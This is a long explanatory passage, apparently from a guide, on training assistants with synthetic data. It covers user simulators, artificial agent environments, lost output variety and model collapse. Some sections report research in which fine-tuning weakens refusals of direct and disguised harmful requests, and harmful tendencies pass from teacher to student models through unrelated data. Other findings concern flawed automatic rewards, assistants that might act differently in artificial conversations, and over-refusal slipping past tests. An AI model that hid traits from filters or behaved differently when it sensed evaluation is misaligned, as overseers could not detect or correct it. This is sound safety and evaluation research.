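UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, had an index of 62.0, well below GPT-4o mini's 72.1. Yet Suh and colleagues used the same basic method to build the simulator they trained their best assistant with.

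The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. WildChat users pursue their own goals in open-ended conversations, while the customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions and keep track of names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it averaged 4.8 order numbers and similar details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM-8B and the three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the simulators' difficulty following instructions, not to realistic behaviour. Suh and colleagues likewise expect their simulator to struggle with τ-bench's long instructions.

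The two studies also measured different things. The index compares average behaviour and ratings, while Suh and colleagues measured what an assistant learned. A simulator can use too few polite words and still give the assistant valuable practice with vague requests. Its ratings count for a sixth of the index, but they don't affect training if a separate judge provides the reward. The agent's success rate with a simulator can also match its rate with real customers for the wrong reason, because a confused simulator can make a task as hard as a vague customer would.

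Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely simulators resembled people with the WildBench results. Simulators that were closer to people in message length, meaning and when they ended a conversation tended to train better assistants. Average word length and capitalisation showed no such relationship. This is weak evidence because it covers only a handful of simulators, but it suggests that the parcel company should measure behaviour that changes the assistant's task, such as how often customers omit a tracking number or give up.

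A simulator can do well on both kinds of measure. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained one on human conversations and on people's own accounts of why they had written each message, then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 realistic behaviours, such as gradually changing a request. It scored higher than the leading general-purpose models on the User-Sim Index. Agents trained with it also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 instead of 26.1 across eight test environments. The advantage held with all nine language models that played the user in testing, none of which was used in training. There was no test with people, however, so this evidence is weaker than that from the user study.

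### Synthetic data for training the simulator

A company without many logs might generate the messages it needs to train its simulator. Wu and Khatua spent a month on this idea while developing HumanLM, a user simulator from Stanford (*Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*). Their synthetic replies to Reddit posts had too little variety. For a post asking whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, the models agreed or disagreed for very similar reasons. Real users also mocked the post, analysed how Reddit works or argued that ignoring politics is a privilege.

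Wu and Khatua trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning method. The reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the one in the data. It rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely rose on the real ones, so a developer using only the synthetic data would have thought the method was working. They also found that GPT-4o mini's replies were highly predictable to a different model, Qwen3-8B, while people's replies were much less so.

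The experiment shows that synthetic replies are easier to imitate, but not which data makes a better simulator. Wu and Khatua didn't report how well the model trained on synthetic replies predicted real ones, and they didn't use either model to train an assistant. The reward is also a poor measure of realism when people disagree. If ten people would each answer a post differently, even a perfect simulator will often fail to match the one reply in the data.

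Real data isn't always enough either. The version of HumanLM that Zhou and colleagues tested had an index of 46.9, the lowest of the four specialised simulators. Commenting on a post is very different from changing a flight, so real comments may be unrealistic training data for a simulated airline customer.

### Artificial environments for agents

If the parcel assistant can redirect deliveries, its training requires records to look up and tools to use, as well as a simulated customer. The company can't let a half-trained agent redirect real parcels, but it can build an artificial environment with invented customers and orders, functions such as "change address", and written rules. A language model can generate much of this material. After each conversation, a program checks whether the agent left the records in the right state and sets the reward accordingly.

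That check may not reflect what customers want. In τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and judged 33% of the program's successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement may be the customers' mistake, since they might not notice that an agent changed the wrong record. But τ-bench also has known errors in its tasks and rewards, and an agent trained on such rewards would learn from them.

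Making simulated customers more difficult doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced sentences in simulated customers' replies with the word "inaudible" in brackets. They trained agents with and without these replacements on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5 4B, in percent, when customers' replies were complete and when each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced.

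| Customers' replies in training | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Agents trained on masked replies handled them no better than agents trained on complete ones. Telling an agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often, but barely changed its success rate. The agents struggled to recognise which missing details mattered.

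Bao and colleagues got better results by changing the training method. Before each action, the agent wrote down what the task required and what was still missing. Training then compared actions from different conversations that had reached a similar point, instead of giving every action in a conversation the same credit. With masked replies on ToolWOZ, these changes raised the success rate of a 2-billion-parameter model from 72.0% to 76.8%. Part of the gain may come from a short SFT stage that the standard method didn't have.

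The masking is more like a bad phone line than a vague customer. The agent can see where a sentence is missing, whereas someone who types "still nothing??" gives no sign of what they left out. The simulated customer also acts as if the agent has received the missing sentence.

These experiments tested agents in artificial environments, so they don't show how well the agents would work with a company's real tools. The parcel company's system may time out, return incomplete records or store addresses in several formats. Before letting the agent change anything, the company could give it read-only access to the real system and compare its proposed actions for recent requests with what staff did.

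## Checking for lost variety, robustness and transfer to real situations

The parcel company's tuned assistant may win most comparisons and still have become worse in ways that a win rate doesn't measure. A win rate is usually based on one answer per prompt, so it can't show whether the assistant now gives every customer nearly the same reply. The test prompts are also mostly ordinary requests, so the win rate says little about how the assistant handles harmful requests, misleading messages or situations unlike the training data. The company has to test for these problems separately.

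### How to measure variety

One way to measure variety is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often two answers match. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent answers match with probability

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The effective number of answers is $1/C$. A model that chooses equally among five answers has an effective number of 5.

Suppose when a parcel is lost, the company's staff offer a replacement 40% of the time, a refund 30%, a voucher 20% and a phone call 10%. Then $C$ is 0.30 and the effective number is 3.3. If the assistant offers a replacement 70% of the time, a refund 20% and a voucher 10%, $C$ is 0.54 and the effective number is 1.9. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's $C$ by that of the people it should resemble. A ratio above 1 means the model's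 output varies too little, and here the ratio is 1.8.

To estimate $C$, the company can sample 16 answers to a prompt and count the matches among the 120 pairs. Long answers almost never match exactly, so researchers usually score how similar each pair is instead, typically by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

Comparing the assistant with people matters because more variety isn't always better. If a customer asks for the returns deadline, every answer should give the same date. Skobelev and colleagues found models that were more varied than people and models that were less varied. Before fine-tuning, three of their four small models gave too little variety on survey questions, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. SFT on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both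 directions. More preference pairs might not do the same, because preference tuning teaches a model which answers people like, not how often they would give each one.

### Where models lose variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of the 7B Olmo 3 models' answers after each stage of training, by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and calculating the average distance between their embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

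| Olmo 3 model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning first) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in SFT, where it learned from the answers of two other models. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT version, and a second round of SFT on data from more sources restored some of the variety. DPO then removed much of it again. The two models' data differed in several ways, so the number of sources may not fully explain the results. Still, a developer who measures variety only before and after DPO could miss most of the loss.

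Story writing shows most clearly that a high win rate can hide a loss of variety. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both tuned models, yet an LLM judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader who asked either tuned model for ten stories would get a lot of repetition. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

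The Think model's stories scored much higher than the base model's for variety in wording (0.80 compared with 0.23) but lower for variety in meaning (0.20 compared with 0.54). Measuring only wording would have missed the loss of variety in meaning.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again using only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. The parcel company can likewise remove unacceptable answers before it measures variety.

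Lost variety can also make later training less effective, because the assistant learns little from preference pairs made from its own answers when those answers are nearly the same.

Repetition can sometimes be traced to particular training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. If the company's assistant keeps repeating a phrase, searching the training answers for it is an easy first step.

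### People's taste for familiar text

Human labels can narrow a model too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward that an annotator's choices imply as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a base model gives to it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above 0, annotators prefer the more predictable of two equally good answers.

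To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, which rates correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The more predictable answer tended to receive a higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 (both ±0.07), depending on which base model measured predictability. However, the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, and in that case the annotators were right to prefer it.

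Putting this reward into the objective for reinforcement learning gives an ideal tuned model of

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 2, and the tuned model produces the first joke 69% of the time. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, that share rises to 88%. We can't use the HelpSteer estimates directly in this formula, because they are based on average predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

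Zhang and colleagues measured a preference for predictable text and inferred from the formula that this preference causes much of the narrowing. The inference is plausible, but the preference can't explain why the Think model loses variety during SFT, which uses no preference labels. Switching to AI labels may not help, since Awuni and colleagues found that LLM judges also tend to favour text that is familiar to them.

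Tuned models keep some variety that ordinary prompts don't bring out. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one answer at a time, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A developer who needs varied training prompts from a tuned model can try this before changing how the model is trained.

### Similar answers from different models

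Another remedy is to generate data with several models, but this works less well if the models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 is the highest possible score. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

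Those scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that the researchers found for answers to different requests, partly because answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used answers from the original study to measure the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains unexplained.

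Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 80.5% of 750 answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, but that is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They collected a few answers from crowdworkers but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The parcel company has a better baseline, since it has years of replies that its staff wrote before they had language models.

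Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each example. Reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less closely when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were similar in overall quality. If customers disagree about what makes a good reply, training an assistant on an LLM judge's labels may therefore make it suit one taste and neglect the others.

### Training on answers from several models

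Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested whether using several generators reduces the narrowing. They started with Dolly, a collection of 15,000 requests with answers written by people. Using only SFT, they trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the human answers, on answers from a single Llama model, or on a mixture of answers from four models of similar size.

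The main measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The table shows the 8B model's average perplexity on human-written answers not used in training. Lower is better.

| Answers used for fine-tuning | Perplexity on human answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.33 |
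| One small model (Llama 3.1 8B itself) | 11.04 |
| Four small models | 6.88 |
| People | 4.34 |

Training the 8B model on its own answers made it worse at predicting human text, while training it on answers from four models made it better. Training on human answers gave the best result, though the test favours this because its text comes from the same collection. The wording within each answer stayed about as varied as before when the model was trained on the four-model data, but became slightly less varied when it was trained on its own answers.

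Differences in variety of meaning were not significant. But this measure compared sentences from answers to different requests, so a model could score well even if it always answered a given request in the same way. The study supports using several generators to reduce the narrowing, but doesn't show that the resulting model gives more varied answers to the same customer question. It also can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effects of their other differences, such as style and length. For the 8B model, the single-source data came from the model itself, so some of the mixture's benefit may come from learning from another model, not from using several.

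### Safeguards after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt tested their models with direct and disguised harmful requests. Both human and synthetic training data often weakened the safeguards, although a few versions of the 70B model became no worse on direct requests. Human data weakened the safeguards against direct requests much more than synthetic data did. Disguised requests exposed weaknesses after both kinds of training.

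The harmful answers also differed in quality. Models tuned on synthetic data usually kept writing clear, competent answers, while those tuned on human data often wrote poor ones. A competent answer to a harmful request is more dangerous because it is more likely to be usable. The size of this difference is uncertain because a Llama model scored both harmfulness and quality. It may have favoured the style of the synthetic data, part of which came from Llama models, or marked down short answers. The human training answers were only about a third as long as the synthetic ones.

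Training on answers from several generators didn't reliably preserve safeguards, so variety and safety need separate tests. A mixture of answers from small generators was safer than a single model's answers, but a mixture from medium-sized or large generators made the 70B model less safe on disguised requests than a single model's did.

These results concern SFT and may not carry over to preference tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues' earlier finding is more direct evidence for DPO. Models became much less safe when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers than when the model wrote both answers. The parcel company should send its assistant the same set of harmful requests before and after every round of training, even if all the training data is about parcels. The set should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about posting kitchen knives, because an assistant that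 refuses everything would pass a test containing only harmful requests.

### Shortcuts learned from generated data

A model can also do well on ordinary test questions by using a shortcut that fails on unusual ones. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to make models rely more on such shortcuts, because the model that generates the data may repeat its own shortcuts in the examples it writes.

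They used a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to say yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. It fails for "The courier thanked the customer" and "The customer thanked the courier", which contain the same words. An existing test, HANS, is designed to catch such shortcuts.

Zhang and Pavlick made six starting models by training Llama 2 7B on between 0 and 391,722 examples from MultiNLI, a general dataset for the task. They then trained each model on up to 73,080 more examples, either from MultiNLI or from another copy of Llama 2 7B that had learned to write similar ones. If synthetic data reinforced the shortcut, scores should have fallen on HANS while rising on MultiNLI.

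That pattern appeared clearly for only one of the six starting models, the one first trained on 20,000 examples. On the general test, synthetic data helped the less-trained models about as much as original data did, if there was enough of it. On HANS, the harder test, original data usually helped more or did less harm, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected. Overall, the results did not support their main hypothesis.

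The generated examples suggest why. Pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first were about twice as common in the synthetic data. But the answer to those pairs was yes about 92% of the time in the synthetic data and 90% in the original, so the shortcut of always answering yes to them was almost equally reliable in both. When Zhang and Pavlick built a synthetic dataset in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the examples designed to catch it fell towards zero. How strongly a shortcut predicts the right answer seems to matter more than whether a model wrote the examples.

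This was one shortcut in a classification task with an older model, so it is weak evidence about preference tuning in general. The parcel company can still copy the method. If most generated messages containing the word "refund" are requests for one, it should test the assistant on messages such as "I don't want a refund, I want my parcel". It can then use only these cases to compare assistants trained on real messages with assistants trained on generated ones.

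### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Checking the content of training data may not be enough when another model wrote it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They gave a teacher a strong liking for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appears only some of the time. Researchers have found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small Qwen and Gemma models.

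The usual experiment starts the teacher and the student from the same model, so the results are most relevant to a developer who generates data with one tuned version of a model and uses it to train another version. They give much less reason to worry about a Llama student that learns from an unrelated teacher.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how the form of training affects this inheritance. They fine-tuned a teacher on harmful answers to a narrow set of requests, such as those for medical advice. A student that started from the original, well-behaved model then learned from this teacher on harmless requests in one of three ways.

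In SFT, the student was trained to imitate answers the teacher had written. In off-policy distillation, it was also given the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student generated the answers itself, and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token in them. The harmful tendency passed to the student in all three cases, about equally strongly with both forms of distillation and more weakly with SFT.

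The on-policy result is the most surprising, because the student inherited the tendency without being trained on any text the teacher had written, so filtering the teacher's text could not have prevented it. When Askin and colleagues changed the data but kept the same teacher, the data affected how much of the tendency the student inherited, while the teacher largely determined which kinds of requests the tendency affected most. An aligned teacher could also restore good behaviour in a harmful student.

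They did not test preference labels. A label carries far less information than a probability for every token, so the risk is probably smaller. Li and colleagues likewise found weaker preference leakage when a teacher only labelled pairs. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results can't show whether the effect occurs without it.

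Suppose the parcel company tuned one version of its assistant to sell express delivery and now uses that version to write training answers about opening hours. Deleting every answer that mentions express delivery might not stop a student model from learning to promote it. To check, the company could train one student on the remaining answers and another on answers to the same questions written by the assistant before its sales training. If the first student recommends express delivery more often, it has learned to do so from the remaining answers.

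### From artificial scenarios to real ones

Much of the data described so far puts the assistant in invented situations, with simulated customers or made-up orders. The company hopes that what the assistant learns there will carry over to real customers, but it may not.

*Narrow finetuning is different*, a post by AI safety researchers, gives several reasons why training on one narrow kind of data can have unusual effects. The training doesn't directly control what the model does elsewhere, so its other behaviour can change in unwanted ways. The model may also overemphasize the subject of the training data. The researchers suspect that behaviour learned this way is fragile and disappears when the context changes.

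Their evidence is mostly anecdotal. When one of them trained models on generated documents containing a false claim, the models sometimes mentioned it in barely related conversations. Models trained on a mixture of such documents and ordinary text still treated the claim as true, but it seemed less prominent. The suspicion about fragility has less support, although a researcher replying to the post reported a small test in which a behaviour was more fragile when a model learned it in fine-tuning than when it learned it from the start.

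Askin and colleagues measured how harmful behaviour spreads after narrow training. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers that covered one topic (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on the other combinations. The behaviour spread widely, but more easily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task. Further training on good answers for almost any one combination removed most of the harmful behaviour from all of them. If useful behaviour spreads in the same way, an assistant that learns to ask for missing details about late parcels should also ask about damaged ones, but may not when it summarises a complaint for staff.

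Style could also limit transfer, because an assistant might learn to recognise artificial conversations and behave differently in them. Simulated customers leave clues, such as the excessive politeness that Zhou and colleagues measured, and Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to treat users differently according to their background descriptions. Neither finding shows that assistants trained on simulated customers behave worse with real ones. But if they do, a test set written in the same artificial style won't reveal the problem.

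To check, the company could take 200 real messages that lack a tracking number and have someone rewrite each one in the tidy style of the training data, without adding any information. The assistant should ask for the number equally often in both versions. If it asks in 90% of the tidy versions and only 60% of the originals, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the assistant's behaviour depends on the style of the message. The company could then add real messages to the training data, or make the generated ones messier, and repeat the test on new messages to see whether the change had worked.

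## Reusing a model's outputs to train its successors

Suppose the parcel company retrains its assistant every month. After the first release, the assistant writes most of the replies in the logs, so each new version learns largely from the previous version's answers. A fault too small to matter in one round may grow over many rounds. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety model collapse.

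### How sampling alone removes variety

The simplest case doesn't involve a language model. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, such as the lengths of staff replies, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average too small by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. Now draw $n$ numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat. After $t$ rounds, the expected variance is

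$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$, 99% remains.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when estimating the variance removes this average shrinkage but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still falls to zero in the long run, while the distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

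A loss of variance affects rare cases most. If staff replies average 60 words with a standard deviation of 20, about one in 44 is longer than 100 words. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays at 60, only about one in 2,100 is that long.

Rare replies can also disappear. Suppose each version of the assistant copies the frequencies it finds in 100 replies about lost parcels. A reply that staff give 10% of the time will almost certainly appear in the first 100, but one they give 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent, in which case no later version can learn it.

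Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out how fast this happens. Their measure is $C$, the chance that two replies match, which was 0.30 for the company's staff. Each round multiplies $1 - C$ by $1 - 1/n$ on average, where $n$ is the number of replies per round. After 100 rounds of 100 replies, the expected $C$ is 0.74, and the effective number of replies has fallen from 3.3 to about 1.3. Eventually, only one reply survives. Each reply's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so it is 40% for offering a replacement and 10% for a phone call. With the company's figures, the formulas put the average time until one reply remains between 93 and about 6,900 rounds. The simulations suggest that this time grows roughly in proportion to $n$, which would put it nearer the lower figure.

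### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper in *Nature* made model collapse widely known, also tested a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. They then had the tuned model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training text, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

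In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept none of the original text after the first round. They describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which must be the size of the increase, since the first model scored 34. The models became much worse but were still far better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning. In the other version, the researchers added a random 10% of the original text in every round and saw only minor degradation. This version also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text.

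Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that it would never have produced. The ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition didn't help and roughly doubled perplexity.

The models' use of beam search was another cause, besides sampling error. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so each artificial dataset was less varied than the model that generated it. This made the experiment harsher than the normal-distribution example, and keeping so little original text made it harsher still.

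### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption that each generation's data replaces all earlier data. It compares replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data and all the synthetic data produced so far.

Their analysis of linear regression shows why the two differ. A model learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs, using $T$ examples with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. The error of the first model is

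$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

With replacement, the error after $n$ rounds is $nE_1$, because each round adds as much error as the first. With accumulation, the labels added in round $i$ make up only a share $1/i$ of the data, and their effect on the squared error is $1/i^2$ as large:

$$E_n = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

Accumulated datasets are also larger, which could explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs but gets as many examples as it would with accumulation. The table gives the errors as multiples of $E_1$.

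| Round | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data slows the growth in error, but only accumulation puts an upper limit on it. The calculation is relevant to the parcel company because the inputs stay real throughout and only the answers are synthetic. So new customer messages every month would not be enough to protect the assistant if it kept learning only from its own latest replies.

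Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table gives the loss on test stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 to about 18.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
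|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, favouring likely words when generating | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

When the purely synthetic dataset grew to the size of the accumulated one, the smaller GPT-2 model's loss in round 4 was 2.18, so the extra data again explained only part of the difference. The second row shows how much favoring likely words harms the model when the old data is gone, which supports the suspicion about beam search in the *Nature* experiment.

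Accumulation seems to improve the models, but later models also trained for longer because they had more data. Longer training made a large difference in another of the paper's tests, which used only a fifth of the stories. The loss was 2.56 after one pass over them. Accumulating three rounds of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, but three passes over the original stories alone lowered it further, to 1.99.

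GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. The stories count as real data here because the test stories came from the same source. The models were protected by continued access to the distribution they had to match, not by access to human writing.

Average error can also hide the loss of rare details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features but no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories.

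### Whether a small synthetic share can hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their analysis of regression, adding more training data can stop improving the model even if only one example in a thousand is synthetic. Using a very large model may reduce this effect but doesn't remove it. Their experiments with language and image models agree with the theory.

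A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose real parcels take 3 days on average, and a model invents records in which they take 5. If 1% of the records are invented, the average approaches 3.02 days as the dataset grows, and adding more data in the same proportions won't bring it to 3. If only 0.1% are invented, the average approaches 3.002 days, an error that may be too small to matter.

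The two regression results are compatible because they assume different kinds of error in the synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' synthetic labels contain random noise, so the model's error shrinks towards zero as each round's dataset grows. *Strong Model Collapse* counts any data whose distribution differs from the real one as synthetic, and a systematic difference doesn't average out. Under that definition, the graduates' tidy questions could cause strong collapse even though people wrote them. The same distinction between noise and bias matters for AI labels.

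Seddik and colleagues asked how much synthetic data a developer can safely use if the original data stays in every round of training. The limit depends on what the developer wants to preserve. Suppose the company trains each version on the same 100 staff replies and 1,000 replies from the latest assistant. The researchers' formula implies that the expected $C$ settles at 0.31, close to the staff's 0.30, even though ten in eleven replies are synthetic. Without the staff replies, the expected $C$ would approach 1.

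Even if replies stay varied, however, the same ones may not remain common. Seddik and colleagues prove that the probabilities stay close to the first model's if the synthetic data is exponentially smaller than the real data. This limit is probably very cautious, and the theorem doesn't show that a model trained on more synthetic data would drift far. In a small test on Shakespeare's text, a GPT-2-style model drifted further and further when trained on synthetic data alone but stayed stable on a mixture of real and synthetic data.

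They also simulated training each model on data from only the last few models, which delayed collapse but didn't prevent it. When each model instead drew its data at random from the original data and the outputs of all earlier models, only one of 100 simulations collapsed to a single answer within 500 rounds, even with just ten examples per round. If the parcel company deletes old logs to save storage, it should therefore keep the original staff replies.

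*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats the amount of real data needed as an open question, but describes small fixed shares as insufficient on current evidence. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) reports a test of different synthetic shares over ten rounds, using web text. Its fitted formula implies that perplexity rises by about 2% in total if 10% of the data is synthetic, and more than quadruples if 90% is. The fitted rate, 0.181, is almost identical to the 0.183 that the paper's economic theory predicts. Such close agreement is unusual, so the result needs independent replication before anyone uses it to choose a mixture.

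### Different meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error compared with real data, while others require the error to rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Other definitions concern changes in the distribution of outputs, such as variance shrinking to zero, rare cases disappearing, distinct groups of cases vanishing or merging, and models producing things that never occur in real data. The last concerns scaling, or how much a model improves as its dataset grows.

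Two teams can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and others, the error of a face-generating model doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They took the rise in error as evidence of collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

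Schaeffer and colleagues then asked which kinds of collapse are likely when companies pretrain large models on the web. They assumed that datasets and computing power keep growing, filtering improves, and synthetic text accumulates alongside real text, which makes up a shrinking share of the data. The table shows their forecasts.

| Meaning of collapse | Forecast under these conditions |
|---|---|
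| Error rises catastrophically or without limit | Won't happen |
| Rare cases or distinct groups of cases disappear | Some will, but how many and how fast is unclear |
| More data brings less improvement than before | Possible, but the size of the change is unknown |

Schaeffer and colleagues aren't neutral, since two of them also co-authored Gerstgrasser's paper, but they concede the point about rare cases in their forecast. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse or Thrive* that a more restricted form of accumulation works less well. When all the data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of fixed size, performance slowly gets worse.

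The forecasts also don't necessarily apply to fine-tuning. Old web pages stay available unless someone removes them, but a company decides which answers to keep in its training file. If it replaces last year's file with this month's logs, it recreates the conditions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unrealistic for the web.

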